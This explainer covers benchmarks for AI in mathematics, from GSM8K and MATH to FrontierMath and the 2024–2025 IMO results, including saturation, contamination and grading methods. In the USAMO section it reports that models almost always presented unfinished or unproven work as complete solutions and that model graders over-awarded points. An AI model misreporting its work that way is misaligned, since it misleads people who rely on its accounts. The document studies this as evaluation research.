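# Benchmarks for AI in mathematics: from word problems to research

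## What a mathematics benchmark is, and how the field came to use them

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of judging answers, used by researchers to compare AI systems. Mathematics suits this purpose because an answer is usually either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers routinely quote benchmark scores when they release a new model. In 2021 the standard tests were school word problems and contest questions. By late 2026 researchers were testing models on problems that no mathematician had solved.

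### The four parts of a test

Every benchmark has a set of problems, a way to judge answers, conditions and a score. One example is a September 2026 test from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, built from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, and that nobody had answered. A program checks the proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. Its score is the share of the 68 that it settles, and the best of the first five models got 3%.

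AI systems had already solved a few Erdős problems before this test existed, but the most impressive results came from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how many problems they had tried or what they had spent. A single solved problem is evidence that a system can solve that problem, but nobody can work out a success rate without knowing the failures too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the test, therefore requires the same problems and the same budget for every model, with no human help.

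Conditions differ considerably between tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a set of research-level problems with known answers. Under its instructions, the model can run Python code, the session ends at one million tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one), and a correct answer earns one point while anything else earns none. The problems can also be faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. These errors had caused some models to lose points for correct answers.

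### Three kinds of judge

The simplest way to grade a model's answer is to have a program check only the final result. Researchers call this a final-answer test. One question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, asks how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The program compares the last number in the model's answer with 72. The method also works for harder problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 high-school contest problems whose answers a program can compare character by character once they are in a standard form. The weakness of final-answer tests is that a lucky guess earns full marks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), noted that some solutions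 reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

Much of mathematics does not end in a number. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number. This is a natural-language proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, and someone has to check that each step follows. In *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), expert graders drew up a marking scheme for olympiad proofs, and two judges independently marked each anonymous solution. Proof-based tests are small because this marking takes expert time.

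A formal proof removes the reader. It is a proof in a language that a computer can check step by step, and the most prominent such language is Lean. The odd-number claim looks like this in Lean:

`example (a b : ℕ) : (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by ring`

Everything before the `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. Here the proof is one instruction, `ring`, which carries out the algebra. `ring` comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, then checks the steps that `ring` produces and rejects the file if any step fails.

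Two difficulties remain. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, which is harder when an AI system does the translating (autoformalization). Formal proofs can also be far longer than their prose versions. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. So a model can have the right idea for a proof and still fail a Lean test.

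### Why scores need care

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation using the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They estimate the error of each score s as √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the square root of the number of questions, and combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap s₁ − s₅ divided by the combined error. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the combined error, and Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or above high.

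Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on 1,000 questions. The combined error is about 6.2 percentage points, R is about 0.48 and the index is 0.79, so the test counts as saturated. By this measure, 29 of the 60 widely used language benchmarks examined were saturated.

That count depends heavily on the square root. Using the full 1,000 in place of m lowers the combined error to 1.1 points, which makes the three-point gap look real and brings the index below 0.001. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this variant on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. Their ordering of benchmarks from fresh to worn out is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

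Contamination is the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data. A model trained on text that includes "the answer is 72" next to the clip question can repeat it without doing any arithmetic. Training on many similar problems is a milder form. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three word problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem of that type may require real reasoning from the first model but little more than a familiar method from the second.

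Test makers usually respond by keeping problems secret or using new ones. According to *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark paper, hidden problem sets last longer but are harder for outsiders to check. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, though they had only four private ones. Balunović and colleagues test models on contest problems within hours or days of the contest, before the questions can reach training data.

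A score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and calls the model many times. In the Erdős test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the harness provides a command line, a text editor, a computer algebra system, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and a way to hand subtasks to other copies of the model. When OpenAI's own FrontierMath results differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing per problem or a different subset of problems.

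A model's score depends just as much on how many attempts it gets. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. A model that solves any given problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a pass@100 of almost 100%.

Whether pass@N overstates a model's usefulness depends on how its answers are checked. Someone who gets ten different final answers to a question does not know which to believe, so one correct answer among them is of little use. With formal proofs, the checker identifies the correct attempt, so one success in ten is still a success, at ten times the price of a single attempt. In the Erdős test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official single run, which cost roughly $20,000. Over all of Epoch AI's attempts, some with larger budgets, it solved five, for more than $220,000.

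### Machine reasoning before language models

People wanted to mechanise proof long before computers existed. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, trace the idea to Leibniz in the 17th century. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, start with David Hilbert, who in the 1920s proposed to derive all of mathematics from one consistent set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this could not fully succeed, because any sufficiently rich system of that kind leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Machines could still prove many theorems. In the 1950s Martin Davis programmed a procedure that decides statements about the addition of whole numbers. Soon afterwards Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and is regarded by many as the first AI program.

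The Chinese mathematician Wen-Tsun Wu had great success proving geometry theorems by turning them into algebra. For example, one theorem says that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle. If the ends of the diameter are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner is at (x, y), then x² + y² − 1 = 0, because that corner lies on the circle. The angle is right if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation. Harder theorems involve many equations. Wu's method arranges them so that each introduces one new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle squashed flat.

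Most of mathematics has no such recipe, so a program has to search for a proof, and the symbolic programs failed at this. If ten moves are possible at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths to try, and a computer trying a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Ju and Dong call this combinatorial explosion the critical bottleneck of the era. Computers remained useful where people could reduce a problem to a finite list of cases, as in the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map.

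Machine learning revived work on AI in mathematics, because a program that has learned from examples can guess which steps are worth trying. But many of the resulting systems were specialists, and a program that handles only Euclidean geometry cannot be tested on the same questions as one that handles only knots. Language models accept any question in plain text, so it became natural to test them all on the same set.

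Suitable questions took longer to develop. Researchers had been collecting word problems since at least 2014, but Cobbe and colleagues found the early sets too small and several later ones unreliable. One of the later sets, with 100,000 problems, relied heavily on repeated templates, and even its cleaned-up successor had inconsistencies in around 30% of its data. GSM8K and MATH were better, and both quickly became standard. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included GSM8K in a common set of tests for many models. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks, in mathematics and other subjects, in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

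### Contest questions and research

Contestants know that somebody has already solved each contest question, that the solution is short enough to find in the time allowed, and that it needs little beyond the school syllabus. They can therefore drop any approach that gets too long. Mathematicians doing research have no such guarantee. Chen and Jiang describe research as a loop in which mathematicians notice a pattern, try to prove it and look for counterexamples, so they must often find the question first, and it may turn out to be false or hopeless. Even a test made of unsolved problems covers only part of this process, because someone like Erdős has already supplied the questions.

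### The main tests in order

In *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, Skuse gives dates for when the early tests became saturated and regards the International Mathematical Olympiad as too easy for the best systems from 2025. That year, the top five models that Balunović and colleagues tested all scored between 90% and 95% on the AIME, an American school contest. The hardest part of FrontierMath was not saturated until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

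| Test | First used on AI | Judge | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset | 2019 | Program, final answer | 2023 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | Program, final answer | 2023 |
| MATH | 2021 | Program, final answer | 2024 |
| AIME | 2024 | Program, final answer | 2025 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 2024 | Human examiners | 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 2024 | Program, final answer | 2026 |
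| First Proof | 2026 | Expert referees | – |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 2026 | Program that checks the solution | – |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2026 | Lean | – |

Researchers who build theorem provers have kept a separate series of formal tests alongside these, among them miniF2F from 2021 and PutnamBench from 2024.

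## Word problems and contest questions marked by their final answer

Between 2021 and 2025, the usual tests of AI in mathematics were GSM8K, MATH and the AIME, from easiest to hardest. All three are marked by the final answer.

### How the tests work

Cobbe and colleagues paid freelance writers to produce the roughly 8,500 problems in GSM8K. They kept about 1,000 for testing and released the rest for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them.

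In one of the paper's examples, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of the people have 3 sodas each, two have 4 each and one has 5. How many sodas are left?

1. Tina buys 3 × 12 = 36 sodas.
2. Half of six people is 3 people.
3. Those three drink 3 × 3 = 9 sodas.
4. The next two drink 2 × 4 = 8.
5. With the last person's 5, the total is 9 + 8 + 5 = 22.
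6. That leaves 36 − 22 = 14.

The official answer is 11. The reference solution adds an unexplained extra 3 in the fifth step, so a program using this key would mark the correct answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues checked for such errors by having other workers solve every problem again, and repaired or discarded any with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems. At that rate, the test set contains about 17 faulty questions, and a score of 98% is close to the practical maximum.

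MATH consists of problems from American school contests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* sorts them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The marking program accepts equivalent notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2. To find out how hard the problems were for people, the team behind MATH gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

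The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is trivial and a blind guess is right only one time in a thousand. Past AIME questions make up part of MATH's hardest level. The organisers set two papers a year, so a model can be tested on at most 30 new questions a year. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or about 5.5 percentage points, which makes the AIME a poor way to tell two strong models apart.

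### Why long solutions fail

Early language models did badly on these tests. In March 2021, versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH.

Problems with more steps are harder partly because errors compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the answer, it will solve a two-step problem about 90% of the time (0.95²) but an eight-step problem only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). To solve eight-step problems 90% of the time, it would need to get 98.7% of individual steps right.

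This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one. The second assumption was reasonable in 2021. Language models write one token after another, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that they had no mechanism for correcting what they had already written. When the MATH team's largest GPT-2 model wrote out a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, and the team suspected that early mistakes were derailing the later steps.

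Larger models were only slightly more accurate. The MATH paper extrapolated this trend, assuming that only model size would change, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40% accuracy. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters. Fifteen months later, a Google model with fewer than 10¹² parameters scored 50%.

### What raised the scores

The simplest improvement was to get models to write out their reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples with step-by-step solutions before each question. GPT-3's score on GSM8K rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

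Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves mattered. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no words to build on. In another, it gave its answer before the reasoning. Neither variant did better than answering directly.

A second improvement was to generate many solutions and choose among them. Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. They generated 100 solutions per question and kept the one it rated highest. With both models trained on GSM8K's practice problems, this raised GPT-3's score from 35% to 55%. For comparison, a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on questions from the same set, according to OpenAI. With a smaller model, scores began to fall beyond 400 solutions per question, probably because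 a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the verifier with a vote. PaLM answered each question 40 times, and the most common answer became its final one. This raised its GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, then out of 40 attempts the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer gets at most about 4. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, voting selects that mistake.

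Training on mathematical text also helped. Google's Minerva was PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that this training raised the score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6% with one attempt per question, and that voting raised it to 50.3%.

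Many of the remaining errors were miscalculations, which a computer can avoid. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a model writes a short Python program for each question and the computer runs it. For the soda problem, the program could be one line, `3*12 - (3*3 + 2*4 + 5)`. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, this raised the GSM8K score from 65.6% to 72.0%, and to 80.4% with voting. The model still has to understand the question, because running the program doesn't correct a wrong formula.

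OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, effectively saturating the test 17 months after it came out. MATH was not saturated until the reasoning models of 2024. OpenAI trained the first well-known one, o1, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as reaching a correct answer. Such a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it often detects a mistake and tries another approach. A wrong step therefore need not lead to a wrong answer, so the 66% calculation does not apply. According to Skuse, o1 scored 94.8% on MATH.

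Combining these methods raised scores on the AIME. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 papers, its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. By the 2025 contest, the best models scored close to the maximum.

| Date | System | GSM8K | MATH |
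|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | – | 3.0–6.9% |
| October 2021 | GPT-3, trained on GSM8K | 35% | – |
| October 2021 | The same, with a verifier | 55% | – |
| January 2022 | PaLM, written-out reasoning | 56.9% | – |
| March 2022 | PaLM, with voting | 74.4% | – |
| June 2022 | Minerva, with voting | 78.5% | 50.3% |
| November 2022 | Codex running code, with voting | 80.4% | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 92% | – |
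| 2024 | o1 | – | 94.8% |

Researchers still use the saturated tests on weaker systems. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), for example, uses MATH to study how models, most of them compressed to make them cheaper to run, perform when the number of tokens they can write is limited.

### New and altered problems

GSM8K and MATH have been on the web since 2021, answers included, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for this. They took the 100 MATH problems that one version of the model had solved most confidently, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and found that its accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals. Twenty problems is a small sample,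 and the result applies only to Minerva, whose developers knew what was in its training data.

To check more broadly for contamination, the company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, from human writers who worked without language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on the two sets. A model that can solve such problems should do about equally well on both. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and a few families, notably Phi and Mistral, showed a gap at almost every size. Models with a larger gap also tended to assign higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that they had seen some of it in training. But the best models of the time had almost no gap, and even the worst affected solved most of the new problems they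 were expected to solve, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for most of the progress.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on these than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers then added irrelevant clauses to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut scores by up to 65%, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, also scored lower. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training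 data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 90% will vary by about 3 points from one version of the test to the next, so small drops may be chance. Changed numbers can also make the arithmetic harder while leaving the reasoning the same. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex's score fell from 65.6% to 20% or 23% (the paper gives both figures) when it wrote its reasoning in words, but it still scored about 61% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the model had the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

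Neither reply explains the large drops in accuracy on problems like the one about kiwis, where the arithmetic is easy. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has misunderstood the question, because their size doesn't affect the total. The mistake may be natural, since school problems rarely contain useless information and many people would also assume that every detail matters.

Later models cope better with altered problems, but their scores still drop. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrote problems from the Putnam competition, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the originals. Its score fell four or five percentage points when only the variable names changed, and more than ten when the numbers changed but the key steps of the solution stayed the same, while smaller models' scores fell further.

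Questions from annual contests can soon end up in models' training data. Balunović and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 AIME, which had been public for about a year when they tested models on it.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

Even on a new question, a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was correct. Wei and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after one third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went to eat, then answered 12 without subtracting. It was marked right because the number left also happens to be 12.

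Models can get full marks for invalid reasoning on harder problems too. One MATH problem gives two positive numbers a > b with ab = 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, the expression equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b). The sum of a positive number x and 16/x is never less than 8, so the answer is 8. A GPT-2 model received full marks for a solution that used a series of false inequalities to arrive at s²/2 + 2s², where s stood for a + b, and then stated that this equaled 8.

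How often a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K solutions by a Google model and found only one or two that were right by luck. Lucky answers are unlikely when the answer could be any number. Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's answers to 100 MATH questions and estimated that 8% of the correct ones rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, although that comes from at most 20 solutions.

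Marking only the final answer credits more flawed solutions when a model gets many attempts at each question. One version of Minerva got 84.5% of MATH questions right at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 43.4% by majority vote. Some of the difference was real ability that voting had missed. But Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the solutions were flawed on questions where a single attempt had reached the right answer.

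The same weakness can affect training. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a solution correct whenever its final number matched the answer key, so their verifier learned to approve some solutions with faulty reasoning.

Grading only the final answer can also understate a model's ability. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions and found that 46% were almost correct, with a slip in calculation or one missing step. These solutions score zero, though a teacher would give most of them partial credit.

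## Olympiad medals and proofs marked by human examiners

Examiners at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) read a contestant's whole argument, so a right answer reached by luck earns little. The IMO is a yearly contest for school pupils, and each country may send up to six. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, without books or calculators, and have four and a half hours to solve the three problems on each. Each solution gets a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42.

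### How the examiners mark a proof

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), examiners called coordinators read each script, and the leaders of the contestant's own team read it separately. Both follow a marking scheme that a jury of team leaders approved before the contest. The leaders then meet two coordinators to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to the jury. Normally, at most half of the contestants get medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold changes every year with the difficulty of the problems.

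Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes marking a 2024 problem about a snail that has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom, moving one square at a time but not diagonally. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains two. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top and remembers where the monster was. Contestants had to find how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of getting across.

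The answer is three. Two attempts may not be enough, because the snail may meet a monster in the first square it enters in the second row and, on the next attempt, in the first square it enters in the third row. To succeed in three, the snail uses its first attempt to walk along the second row until it finds the monster. If the monster is not at either end of the row, the snail passes it on the left on its second attempt, goes down to the third row, steps right into the square just below the monster, and follows that column to the bottom. The column has no other monster, so the only risky square is the one where the snail entered the third row. If a monster is there, the rest of the third row is safe, so the mirror-image route on the right must work. If the monster in the second row is at either end, the snail needs a different route, shaped like a staircase.

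A test that checks only the final answer would give full marks for the number 3. The IMO's marking scheme gave one point for the main idea of the easy case and another for the main idea of the hard one. Most of the scripts that Chen read got 0, 1 or 7.

### The olympiad as a goal for AI

Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that he saw IMO problems as the hardest kind that bright people can learn to solve somewhat reliably. He co-founded the IMO Grand Challenge, which asked researchers to build an AI that would win a gold medal.

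The challenge's proposed rules avoided disagreement between examiners by having Lean check the proofs. The system would get each problem as a formal statement in Lean and have to return a formal proof that Lean could check within 10 minutes. It would have the same time as a human contestant, unlimited computing power and no internet access. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the contest began. There would be no partial credit, so each problem would earn either seven points or none. In a year when gold required 29 points, a system that solved four problems would score 28 and get a silver medal.

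In November 2023, XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set up the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize). According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, $5 million will go to the first publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard in an approved competition, and the rest will fund smaller progress prizes. The first progress contest, in 2024, was a final-answer test, and XTX Markets reserved most of its $1 million pool for a team that solved at least 47 of 50 problems. No team did. Team Numina won with 29 and had to publish its code, data and model to claim its share.

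### AlphaGeometry

Geometry was the first Olympiad subject that AI handled well, because it suits programs that work by pure deduction. In January 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines such a program, called a symbolic engine, with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from the facts in the problem. If it doesn't derive the result it needs, the language model suggests a new point to add to the diagram, and the engine starts again. This repeats until the proof is complete or time runs out.

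For example, suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine can't derive anything useful from this one fact, the language model might propose adding the midpoint D of side BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD is common to both. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

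Choosing the extra point is the creative step, and there were too few human proofs in a suitable format to train a model to do it, so Google DeepMind generated its own examples. It drew random diagrams, let the engine derive all it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points used in its proof. Some of those points were not needed to state the conclusion, so a solver would have to invent them. This produced 100 million training examples.

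AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, compared with 10 for Wu's method. That set left out problems that its formal language could not express. Of all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 54% and its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 84%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*

### Silver in 2024

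Google DeepMind entered AlphaGeometry 2 for the 2024 IMO together with AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean. To train AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the translated statements. It trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which made it better at finding later ones. During the contest, it also generated variations of the problems and trained on those.

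Human experts translated the six problems into formal languages. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, after two to three days of computation. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions by the contest's rules, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The total was 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold.

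The silver medal came with two large allowances. AlphaProof took up to three days, which no contestant gets, and people translated the problems into Lean for it. However, the problems were new, and Lean had checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so the markers had little to dispute.

### Language models and the 2025 USA olympiad

Ordinary language models need no translation, but in early 2025 they could not write olympiad proofs. The MathArena team (Balunović and colleagues) showed this by giving leading reasoning models the six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the contest, which has the same format as the IMO. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants marked each proof out of seven.

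The first models tested all scored below 5% on the USAMO. OpenAI's o3-mini got about 2%, though it solved most of that year's AIME questions.

For example, one of the problems asks for which positive integers k the sum C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ is divisible by n + 1 for every n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. For n = 4 it is 2 + 2·4ᵏ + 6ᵏ, and every even k works again. A few more cases suggest the correct answer, all even k, which is all a final-answer test would ask for. But checking cases doesn't prove the claim for every n, and most of the seven points are for the proof.

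The markers often found that models had checked small cases and treated the pattern as proven. Models also skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial. Some put a final answer in a box when the problem required only a proof, probably because they had been trained on final-answer questions. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their work as a complete solution. When the MathArena team had language models do the marking, the models gave up to 20 times as many points as the human markers.

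Scores rose quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released a few days after the contest, got about a quarter of the points, and Google's Deep Think mode got about half in May. By the summer, the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* For the 2026 contest, LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, at 36 out of 42 points. Two language models marked its proofs against schemes written by human experts, and the lower score counted.

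### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems worked from the official problem statements, kept to the contestants' time limits and wrote natural-language proofs. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had needed people to translate the problems into Lean and had taken up to three days.

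Google's system explored several approaches in parallel and combined them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, add that Google trained it further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. IMO coordinators marked the system's proofs by the same criteria as the students' scripts. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Willison reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, that its model had no tools or internet access. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists to mark each proof.

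The choice of markers mattered because both systems got 35 points, the minimum for gold that year, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's team, objected that OpenAI had not used the IMO's official marking guidelines, TechRepublic reports. The proofs might have passed anyway. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* checked the published answers to three of the problems and expected all of them to get full marks, despite the odd language of OpenAI's.

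The companies also quarrelled over when to publish. The IMO had asked the AI developers cooperating with it to wait until 28 July, so that the students would get their share of attention first. OpenAI published on the day of the closing ceremony. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, OpenAI said an IMO board member had given it permission to publish once the ceremony was over. Willison records that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, responded that his company had waited out of respect for the board's request. The IMO then let the cooperating companies publish on 21 July.

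The IMO had no formal rules for AI entries. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, company staff asked coordinators for marks on the spot at the closing party. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped set and mark the problems, disputes the phrase "officially graded". The coordinators could confirm that the proofs were correct, but the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the IMO could not check how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, which quotes him, also points out that a system may write many solutions and submit the best, and that contestants would probably score higher too if they could do the same.

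Members of the Lean community did not think either result met the Grand Challenge, because neither system used Lean or was open source. In the discussion *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), one member called the challenge "sort of dead". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, insisted that its purpose had always been to promote theorem provers and open-source methods.

The 2025 problems were also unusually uneven in difficulty. Chen found the first five surprisingly accessible, and 45 contestants tied on 35 points. The sixth, which neither company's system solved, was extremely hard. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112, which requires a much less obvious arrangement that depends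 on 2025 being 45². Because five problems were easier and one was out of reach, the results gave little evidence of how the systems would do on problems of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* adds that the gold medals only fulfilled the potential that earlier models had shown on the USAMO.

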